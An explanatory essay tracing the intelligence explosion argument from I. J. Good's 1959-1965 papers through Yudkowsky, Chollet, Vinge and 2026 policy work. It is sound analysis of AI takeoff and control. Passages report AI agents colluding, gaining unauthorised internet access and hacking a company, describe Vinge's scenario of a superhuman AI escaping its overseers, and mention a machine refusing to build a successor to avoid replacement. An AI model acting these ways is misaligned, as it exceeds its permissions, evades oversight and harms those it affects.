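# One machine or many: the intelligence explosion argument since I. J. Good's 1965 paper

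## What the intelligence explosion argument says and what "one machine" can mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. The best-known argument for it comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagines a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and argues that such an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones. The idea has since reached policy papers such as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which urges governments to prepare for one. The paper's more than twenty authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff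 of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Good's best-known sentences are about a single machine, while Chan and colleagues describe a workforce of a great many AI systems doing research inside one company. Both use the phrase "intelligence explosion", so a reader can easily carry over assumptions from Good's description that are not part of the argument itself.

### The argument in three steps

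1. At some point a machine surpasses people at intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so that machine also surpasses people at designing machines.
3. The machines it designs are better designers still, so machines go on improving machines, and progress speeds up.

The first step of the argument assumes more than the conclusion needs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that a machine could be very good at computer science and still bad at manipulating people. The loop requires skill at building AI, and he guessed that an explosion could start well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

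Good thought the last step was beyond question, but later authors dispute it more than any other. A machine twice as good at design gains little if the next improvement is ten times as hard to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion may not follow even if machines can do all of the design work, either because ideas get harder to find or because of a bottleneck, a slow task that limits the speed of the whole process. Training a large AI model is one such bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. A machine that designs the next model in an afternoon still has to wait for the run to finish.

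### Feedback and the shapes of growth

Feedback means that the output of a process goes back into it as input. Take a savings account. If the saver spends the interest and pays in a hundred pounds a year, the balance grows by the same amount each year. If the saver stops paying in but leaves the interest in the account, the balance grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. Hyperbolic growth would need an account whose interest rate rises with the balance. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

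For a version with machines, suppose that AI systems run on computer chips and do all the work of making chips faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published this toy model in 1985, and Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to reach infinity. The more modest claim is that such a curve might fit the real process for a while, over a very large range of ability.

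Ord also warns against reading too much into acceleration. If an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would still be finite at every future date. It could become infinite by a finite date only if the time between one system and its improved successor shrank towards zero. He thinks that very unlikely, since the most important feedback loops take months (a better way of training models) or even decades (a new generation of chipmaking equipment).

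Whether a loop accelerates or peters out depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues consider a one per cent improvement in algorithms, with human labour and computing power held fixed. If this raises the flow of new improvements by more than one per cent, growth speeds up without outside help; if it raises the flow by less, growth slows. Their rough calculation, from September 2026, puts AI research below this threshold, though they think the loops are getting stronger.

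Yudkowsky had posed a similar problem using the analogy of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the count doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below one, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky asked whether improvement in AI could pass a similar threshold, either in a single AI or in a global population of AIs. Passing it depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. That could happen within one machine or across many, so the claim that it would happen in one needs a further argument.

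### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, can produce a faster version of itself, but this does not meet the definition because the faster version applies the same optimisations as before. Repeating the process soon gains nothing, and Yudkowsky uses it as an example of self-improvement that stalls. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes expanding the capacity to improve from doing a task better.

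Several recent authors use the term for more than a program editing its own code, which is what "self" suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "self" as purely structural, and counts improvement through data and through division of labour among many AI agents as well as through code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, since the improver can be an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Ord goes further and includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. Usage this broad makes it harder to separate an explosion from ordinary engineering, where people have long used better chips to design better chips. Chan and colleagues think the new element would be the share of the work that AI takes over.

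There is no agreed threshold for an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI systems building better AI systems, faster each time, which results in exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which perhaps no real process could do. Two people may therefore expect the same future but disagree about whether it includes an intelligence explosion.

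The looser term "takeoff" refers to the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. A takeoff may be slow or fast, and an intelligence explosion is one way it could be fast.

### Three meanings of "one machine"

"One machine" may simply describe what explodes, a single machine that improves, which is the single-machine framing. It may also be a claim about competition, that one project gains far more than the rest of the world. Such an explosion is local, whereas in a distributed explosion many projects, or the whole economy, share the gains. Or it may be a claim about power, that one machine ends up in control, which would be one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

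Each of these can hold while the other two fail. In one hypothetical case, a firm called Marlow sells timetabling software to railways and owns a program that can rewrite its own code. The program improves itself every night, and nothing else in the industry does any research. But Marlow's engineers change jobs and talk, so twenty rivals copy each new version within a week. One machine does all of the improving, but no firm keeps the gains to itself, and the program controls nothing except timetables.

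In another case, Marlow has no self-improving program. It runs ten thousand AI agents, each of which does a small piece of the research and could not do the work alone, and two hundred engineers choose among the results. Strict secrecy prevents rivals from copying them. Marlow's product is soon ten years ahead of everyone else's, so one project has kept the gains. But Marlow still pays taxes, a regulator caps its prices, and a court could close it down.

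One machine could also end up in control even if it never improved itself and the firm that sold it was never ahead. Suppose the twenty-one firms share their methods and advance side by side, with people and many AI agents doing the research at each, and none of them leads. Their systems keep interfering with one another, so the governments concerned sign a treaty that puts a single program in charge of railways, power grids and police dispatch. They buy the program off the shelf and later find that they cannot remove it.

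Serious arguments use speed to connect the three meanings. Yudkowsky sketched an extremely local takeoff, in which a lead of seven days grows into a wide technological gap, and an extremely global one, in which AI systems trade improvements and leads stay small. He granted that the features of each sketch might not occur together. But he held that large enough returns on improvement would produce a single winner under almost any other conditions, and he gave this as his main reason for writing about what explodes as a single thing. Elsewhere in the same report, he used "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

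Arithmetic partly supports him. If ability doubles once a year, a four-week lead puts the leader about 5 per cent ahead of its rival, but if ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it sixteen times as able. Ord expects this widening gap to make winner-take-all outcomes more likely. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the paper by Chan and colleagues, warns that modest leads could become decisive.

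But the calculation assumes the lead stays at four weeks. If the rival can get within a day of the leader by copying, hiring or stealing, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of sixteen to about 10 per cent. So a local explosion needs improvements to come quickly relative to the time copying takes. Even then, a lead in ability does not by itself give the leader control. Chan and colleagues point out that very capable AI systems might still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators, and that the spread of technology to others could help preserve checks on power.

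### Four questions for every account

Since the phrase runs these matters together, it helps to put the same questions to each author:

- What does the improving?
- What does it improve?
- Do the gains spread to rivals?
- How many powerful actors remain at the end?

The improver may be one program, a human research staff with AI assistants, or a largely automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Such an automated workforce would belong to one firm but consist of many machines, so whether the improver is one machine and whether it has rivals are separate questions.

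The improvement could be to a program's own code, a successor system, the training data or the chips. This affects the pace, because developers can use better software in research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. It also affects the kind of explosion. Ord observes that several recent models track the cost of running AI, so the amount of AI labour multiplies in them but individual systems become no more intelligent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the feedback loop to research in several sectors and to the economic output that pays for more research.

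Yudkowsky uses two comparisons to discuss whether gains spread. The ancestors of humans drew steadily ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to the other species. China, by contrast, was growing faster than Australia when he wrote, because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Whether gains spread among AI developers depends on secrecy and on whether an improvement made for one system works in another.

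A count of powerful actors has to include the owners of AI systems as well as the systems themselves, because a company or state whose systems follow its instructions exactly may be the actor that matters.

Where an author sees the danger depends on these answers. If one intelligence explosion outpaces all other progress, then, as Yudkowsky argues, the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI mostly determine what happens afterwards, and the urgent work is to get its aims right before the explosion starts. If many AI systems advance together, making some of them favourable to human interests still does some good, and no single design determines the outcome.

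Machines' aims still matter when there are many machines, because people can lose control of a group as well as of a single machine. In July 2026 OpenAI had some 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

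Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as a separate danger. Obedient machines would not protect against it, because a government or company could use them to overpower the institutions that now restrain it. The paper's proposed safeguards against this danger include legal limits on how governments use AI, and timely access to AI systems for citizens who need to detect and contest abuses.

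## I. J. Good's papers of 1959 to 1965

Good reached his 1965 argument in stages. Where the 1965 paper used the phrase "intelligence explosion", he cited three of his earlier texts: a book review from 1951, an IBM lecture printed in 1959 and an essay from 1962. These texts and the 1965 paper differ on what explodes and how many machines take part.

*A Conversation with I. J. Good*, an interview by Banks (1996), outlines his career. Good took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1941 and then joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he was the main statistician in teams under Turing and others. After the war he taught briefly at Manchester University, made a few suggestions for its computer project and went back to classified government work. Speculation was a sideline, but he took it seriously enough to edit an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" by well-known researchers.

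### The first versions, 1951 and 1959

The earliest text is a few sentences in Good's (1951) review, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, of D. R. Hartree's lectures on calculating machines. Hartree had kept an open mind about whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves". Good took this to mean handling symbols in useful but unpredictable ways. He argued that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, since they needed only a suitable programme and a supply of random numbers. He guessed that a machine would probably match a man's intellect once it "could do its own programming", and that such a machine might become "a modern oracle".

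The review is closer than the famous passage to the later idea of a program that rewrites its own code, though it doesn't describe an intelligence explosion or a second machine.

Good first described the explosion in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), deals almost entirely with artificial neurons and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good turns to what might follow only on the last page. If someone designs a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can put it to work designing a better one. At that point, Good wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur.

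Good described the explosion by its effect on people. He wrote that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In the lecture, Good expected the process to end with many machines. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, and that there would then be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He wanted a longer transition, and he thought work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would give people a chance to adapt.

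Good did not explain why the explosion was so clear, although an earlier page of the lecture contains some of the theory he could have used. He proposed that an organisation with an aim learns when it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making these changes is also a procedure, which he called type II, and the organisation can learn to improve that as well, "and so on". A chess program that changes its openings after a defeat is learning in the ordinary sense, and if it also gets better at working out which defeats the opening caused, it is learning at type II.

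This is very close to recursive self-improvement. But Good used the idea to speculate about layers of the cerebral cortex, and he did not use it on his last page, where each machine passes the work to a better one.

### One machine or several in 1962

Good published his next version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in his own anthology in 1962. It explains in more detail how people might reach the explosion. He thought the main problem was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

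The explosion in this essay is in scientific progress. Good expected medicine and information retrieval to make major advances every month while human scientists played a secondary role. A note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science" and cites the 1951 review and the IBM lecture.

This condition is weaker than the one in the 1965 paper. If the educated machine designed a single successor that could cheaply do the work of a million scientists, and neither people nor machines ever improved on it, medicine would advance rapidly. Good's note would then apply, even though machine intelligence had improved only once.

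Good thought it would be economical for the machines to communicate so well that they acted as one. They would have an advantage over human committees, whose members depend on speech, which is slow. The machines would themselves suggest how to do this, and they would presumably be organised in a hierarchy. If the links between them were close enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether people had one machine or several. Even household and factory robots might fit this pattern, since each could take orders from people while its "brain" was in one of the main machines.

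This seems right when the question is what does the improving. If ten machines share a design problem and pass every result to one another at once, the engineer who receives the finished design has no reason to care whether ten machines produced it or one. Good raises a practical limit in a note to the essay: too many neurons in a brain, natural or artificial, might create insurmountable problems of organisation, just as firms and countries can grow too large. The evidence for this was that genius is close to madness and that people are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good preferred other explanations for both. The difficulty, if real, would also apply to a tightly linked group of machines.

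Good had treated the number of machines as a matter of definition, but when he turned to politics he thought there should sooner or later be only one of these oracles, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He saw this as a possible route to world government.

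He was at least half joking, since the paragraph ends "Oracles of the world unite!", but a serious version of the suggestion would have the same problem. Good gave no reason to expect the machines to agree. Communication lets two machines pool what they know, but it doesn't give them the same aims. If engineers had built one machine to protect American interests and the other to protect Russian ones, a faster link would let each understand the other's demands more exactly, and they could still refuse to merge.

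The single oracle Good described in 1962 would come from a political arrangement or a merger, and he recommended it as a protection against conflict. Most later authors worry instead that one machine will outrun its rivals, which Good did not argue.

Good ended the essay by guessing that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women, but he thought there was probably no ceiling. An editorial note printed after his text contains an early form of the bottleneck objection, which is that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

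### The 1965 passage step by step

Good's 1965 paper began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished a first draft that April. The famous passage comes near the start. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
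4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make,
6. provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third is about what a machine could do and the fourth is about what would happen, so getting from one to the other takes further assumptions. Somebody has to set the machine to work. Good mentioned this in the two earlier versions (its owners "put" it to work in 1959 and "ask" it in 1962) but left it out of the 1965 passage. The improvements also have to keep coming. Good wrote "unquestionably" in both 1962 and 1965, but he didn't discuss how fast the problems get harder either time.

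In the fifth step, "first" marks a threshold that people have to cross only once, because machines can do the inventing after that. The first machine need not be the only one. It can have any number of successors, and another country might independently build a second a month later. Good does not consider that case in the 1965 paper, so he does not address whether the gains spread to rivals. He also makes no proposal there like the one about the United Nations.

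Good's claim about the last invention is that people would no longer need to invent, though they could still do so for pleasure. He had made a broader claim at IBM, where he expected all work to become unnecessary.

The fifth step depends on the sixth, which is easy to overlook. If people lost control of the first machine, they would badly need another invention, a way to regain control. Good's remedy is also strange, because the machine itself is to explain how to control it, so people must be able to trust its advice before they can control it. The proviso covers only the first machine, although the third step has already introduced better ones, and nothing in the passage implies that a docile machine would design docile successors.

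Good did not always include the proviso. In the conclusions of the same paper, he judged it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and called it the last invention they need make, without mentioning docility. Some later books also omit the condition when they quote him.

### Successors, or one machine that rebuilds itself

Most of what Good wrote about the explosion describes a succession of machines, in which machine A designs machine B, B designs C, and A may stay unchanged. He wrote in the introduction to the 1965 paper that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He also wondered whether to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete, a question that would hardly come up if the first machine kept improving.

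Good introduced the self-improving machine in reply to an objection. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that this difficulty could be overcome, because even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The 1962 essay contains the same objection and reply about a selfish machine, with growth in size as the example of self-improvement. In both places Good was thinking of additions to the hardware. Self-improvement is a fallback in his argument and takes up only a sentence or two, though readers who know later accounts of self-rewriting software might expect it to be central.

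People have different chances to intervene in the two processes. Somebody has to pay for machine B, build it and switch it on, and can decide against it at any of those points. When a machine adds equipment to itself a piece at a time, there is no such obvious moment to decide, although the machine may still depend on people for the equipment. Good treated the reluctant machine as an obstacle and looked for a way round it, but someone more worried about control might have been glad of a machine that refused to build its successor.

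### What the machine would be made of, cost and be worth

The section of the 1965 paper that contains the intelligence explosion takes up about four of its nearly fifty pages. Some twenty pages deal with cell assemblies, the groups of neurons that the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed as the basis of concepts and behaviour. Good wanted to know how a brain, or a machine like one, could store and recall what things mean. He reckoned that if every proposition could be stated in a hundred ways, a memory that linked statements to one another would need 10,000 links for each one in a memory that linked their meanings. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings, for reasons of economy.

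This part of the paper also shows what he meant by "machine". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", probably a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working at the same time. Tiny radio transmitters, each with a range much shorter than the machine itself, might connect the units. The machine would also be able to use a large computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system. He had already counted several machines in close communication as one in 1962, and the machine he described in 1965 has a great many communicating parts, so it would be unwise to read the singular in the famous passage as a claim about a single box.

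Good discussed the intelligence explosion partly to justify the expense of building an intelligent machine. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a man was not worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

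He gave no calculation for the doubling, though the size of the increase matters a good deal. If an ultraintelligent machine cost twice as much as a human-level one, nobody who could afford the human-level machine would stop there, and the period between the two would be short. Bowden could be right for decades if it cost a thousand times as much. The 1962 estimate, in which a small extra percentage turns a baby into a baby Newton, suggests the same conclusion as the doubling but is no better supported.

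To value an ultraintelligent machine, Good started from C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good used this amount as a unit and suggested that the machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. He added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make humans redundant.

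An artificial copy of all the neurons in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million. A megakeynes is a billion times that sum, so if success were worth a megakeynes, even a very small chance of it could make the project a good bet. But this reasoning assumes that success would be a benefit, and Good had just allowed that it might be a loss.

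Until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership. Others called this relationship "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical". His example was chess, where the computer is faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the person supplies the imagination, although much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine to a master. Good thought the achievements of such partnerships by about 1980 would probably attract large grants for further development. This process involves some feedback, since success brings in money for more research, but the feedback depends on ordinary computers and a great many people, before any ultraintelligent machine exists.

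### One designer against the whole profession

Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", that is, with people one at a time. The third step of the argument needs a different comparison. To start an explosion, the machine must design something better than itself. The natural argument for this is that people designed the machine, the machine is a better designer than people are, and so its design will be better than theirs.

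"People" changes its meaning halfway through that argument. Good's definition makes the machine a better designer than any one person, but does not guarantee that it can outdo all the people who together produced it, with their laboratories, factories and accumulated results. Good expected that many people would have to talk big, and others build small, before the machine reached the drawing board.

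The gap can be large. Suppose 10,000 equally able designers take ten years to produce an ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is worth ten of them. If the next machine needs the same amount of work and the first machine has to do it alone, it will take 10,000 years. If the first machine joins the 10,000 designers instead, it adds 0.1 per cent to the workforce, and the next machine arrives less than four days sooner.

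If the owners now run 10,000 copies, they add the equivalent of 100,000 designers, ten times the original workforce, and people and copies together finish in about eleven months. The whole difference comes from the number of copies, since the machine is no cleverer than before.

At the $100 million per machine that Good suggested in 1959, 10,000 copies would have cost $1 trillion. Two ideas in his earlier texts would help answer this objection. In 1962, the educated machine has the task of designing a far more economical one, which would lower the price of copies, and the 1959 lecture ends with a great many very good machines after a short transition. Good never combined these ideas into an answer, and neither is in the 1965 passage.

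The sums assume that design work simply adds up, but 110,000 designers might achieve less than that because they get in one another's way and wait for the same experiments. Numbers may also not make up for ability. If the next machine requires an idea that no ordinary designer would ever have, a single machine that can have it is worth more than any number of ordinary designers. Good's phrase "far surpass" allows for such a machine. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth 10,000 or a million designers rather than ten, as a defender of the argument could say, but that is a further assumption that does not follow from the definition.

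*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a journal article on the case for existential risk from AI, calls the two abilities "intelligence" and "techne". It defines intelligence as the cognitive capacity of an individual, and techne as a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technological artefacts. Good's definition is about intelligence, but building a better machine takes techne.

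### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, used this gap to argue against any intelligence explosion. His essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, opens with Good's passage, including the proviso about docility. Yudkowsky's response for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes Chollet at length before each answer.

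Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A clever person who grew up 10,000 years ago, with no writing and little knowledge to draw on, could not have done what clever people do now. He thought that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a human being, but that "civilization as a whole" eventually will. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI would be no more able than any of us to develop an AI greater than itself. AI systems would join civilisation and help it keep improving AI. Chollet thought this loop had been running for a long time and produced roughly linear progress.

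The weak point in Chollet's argument is the step from people to machines. The fact that no single person can build a better mind is evidence about people, whose brains are limited in size and speed and who can share their thoughts only slowly. Yudkowsky asked why an AI with a larger and faster brain, perhaps specialised in programming as human brains are not, could not get more done than human civilisation. Chollet would need a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Yudkowsky thought that the chess computer Deep Blue had already refuted that rule. The Go program AlphaGo Zero was a more striking case, because in three days of playing against itself it far surpassed what people had learned about Go over many generations.

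Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated through an online forum under four chess masters. He thought this showed how badly human brains combine, because speech carries so little information between them. Good had made the same point about committees in 1962.

These examples refute the general rule, but they are weaker evidence about the design of AI. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world, whereas people who build AI have to run experiments. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at playing, but neither designed its successor. Teams of engineers designed both programs, using chips and research from the rest of the world, which is how Chollet says AI gets built.

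Yudkowsky had a more direct answer to Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot carry out new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be only fifty times as fast, since the researchers would still have to wait for computers. Making computers a thousand times as fast, without changing the researchers, might speed up progress by a factor of five at most. Nobody has measured either number. But if brains are not a bottleneck, faster thinking should barely speed up progress, which is hard to believe.

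Yudkowsky was less consistent about whether the improver has to be one machine. Chollet had complained that the theory treats intelligence as a property of individual agents. Yudkowsky replied that it matters little whether a computing system consists of a hundred agents or a single agency, so long as it behaves coherently towards a goal. This is Good's "matter of definition" again, and it answers part of Chollet's objection, because 10,000 coordinated copies would count as the improver. Later in the reply, however, Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, blamed human bureaucracies, and said he would not expect the same of "a single unified agent". That argument depends on unity, so a hundred agents count as one only if they avoid the troubles of a bureaucracy. Whether 10,000 copies of an AI would manage that is an open question about organisation, which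 Good had raised in a note about oversized brains.

The remaining disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky is over how much a group of machines would depend on the human economy around it. Chollet expected the rest of the system to hold back any one part that improved quickly. Yudkowsky replied that clever agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find them. He imagined one that could design its own proteins and build its own molecular machinery, and so do without most of what people produce. That is a much larger claim than Good's third step, which requires only that a machine design a better machine.

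## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, spoke at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the text of the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

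Good's argument began with a machine that designs machines. Vinge quoted it with approval, but he thought a machine was only one way the Singularity could happen.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed these possibilities:

1. Researchers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
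3. The links between people and computers may become so close that the users reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The "awake" computers come closest to Good's ultraintelligent machine, but Vinge wrote of them in the plural. A network that woke up would include its users. Close interfaces between people and computers, and advances in biology, would produce more intelligent people, and neither route would be limited to one person.

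Vinge took the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence. If four independent routes each had an even chance of success, the chance that all would fail would be about 6 per cent. But the routes are not independent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and a later reprint of the essay adds that the biological route also depends on it indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four might fail together.

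Vinge expected progress to go much faster once minds greater than ours were driving it, and he saw no reason why it should not include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time. This is Good's feedback loop, except that Vinge wrote of "entities" where Good wrote of machines. Vinge supported it with an analogy from evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can work, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.

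The analogy is better evidence for one jump in speed than for a series of them. People have long solved problems faster than natural selection does, but they haven't used that advantage to breed or build better brains. The routes to superhuman intelligence would also repeat at different speeds. A superhuman computer could start work on its successor at once, but biologists who improved human intellect by altering embryos would wait some twenty years for each new generation of researchers.

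### Why amplifying people might be easier

Vinge remarked that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project. He thought the alternative of using computers and networks to extend what people can do, which he called "intelligence amplification", was very likely much easier. An AI project has to find out what human intelligence is and then build machines that have all of it, while amplification starts with people, in whom the hardest development problems have already been solved.

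He thought amplification was under way without most of its developers noticing. In his view, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. Many of the projects he proposed were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, or software that would make a group more effective than its members. Direct links to the brain were more ambitious. He thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

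The Internet was advancing fastest of all these projects, and Vinge thought it might bring on the Singularity "before anything else". He already credited the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups, with helping administrators keep computer systems from breaking down under their own complexity. In the version for *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he still put the Internet ahead of the other projects but dropped the suggestion that it might bring on the Singularity first.

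Vinge's case for amplification concerns how people might first reach superhuman ability, and is much weaker on what would happen next. Suppose a researcher spends half her time thinking and half calculating. A computer that did the calculations instantly would double her speed, but one a thousand times better would not speed her up any further, because she would still have to do the thinking. With a closer interface, the computer could take over some of the thinking too. If it did nearly all of the thinking, though, it would be doing the research itself, and amplification would have become AI.

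Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but admitted that he could not show it. An informal reviewer pointed out to him that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human. Power could therefore end up with very few actors even if none of them was a machine.

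### A mind made of many minds

Vinge distinguished between a mind that is only faster than ours, which he called weakly superhuman, and one that differs in kind, which he called strongly superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, even if it ran at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life. He expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", the title of a 1985 book in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky explained the mind as the joint work of many simpler agents. In Vinge's version, some of the components might be self-aware and as able as a human, and he worried about what their lives would be like.

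Vinge developed the comparison in 1998, in his reply to commentaries on the Singularity collected by the economist Robin Hanson. He suggested that the part of such a creature that made the decisions might be little deeper than a human, while the organisation it coordinated would be far more creative and competent. The same could be said of a very good company with an ordinary chief executive.

The 1993 essay makes such minds even harder to count. Vinge expected them to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection might distinguish self from others. Good had similarly called the number of closely linked machines a matter of definition in 1962. On Vinge's view, the number could also change from day to day, so that a thousand minds might merge for one problem and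 separate for the next. However, bandwidth cannot be the whole test, because a spy with a fast connection to a rival's computer does not become part of the rival.

### What Vinge took from Good

Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage on what an ultraintelligent machine could do, including the claim that the first one would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile. After an ellipsis, he added the forecast from Good's conclusions that people will probably build such a machine, which repeats the claim about the last invention without the condition. The joined quotation reads as one continuous argument that ends with the unconditional claim.

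Vinge also leaves out Good's idea of partnerships between people and computers, which resembles intelligence amplification. He proposed human-computer chess teams without mentioning that Good had used the same example.

Vinge judged that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, whose condition that the machine be docile concerned the same danger. Vinge added an argument that the condition would probably fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year of planning an escape would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that within some years the prisoner would find "helpful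 advice" that led to freedom. The example requires only greater speed, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave.

### Von Neumann's remark and "normal progress"

Vinge cited Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, for the word "singularity". In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

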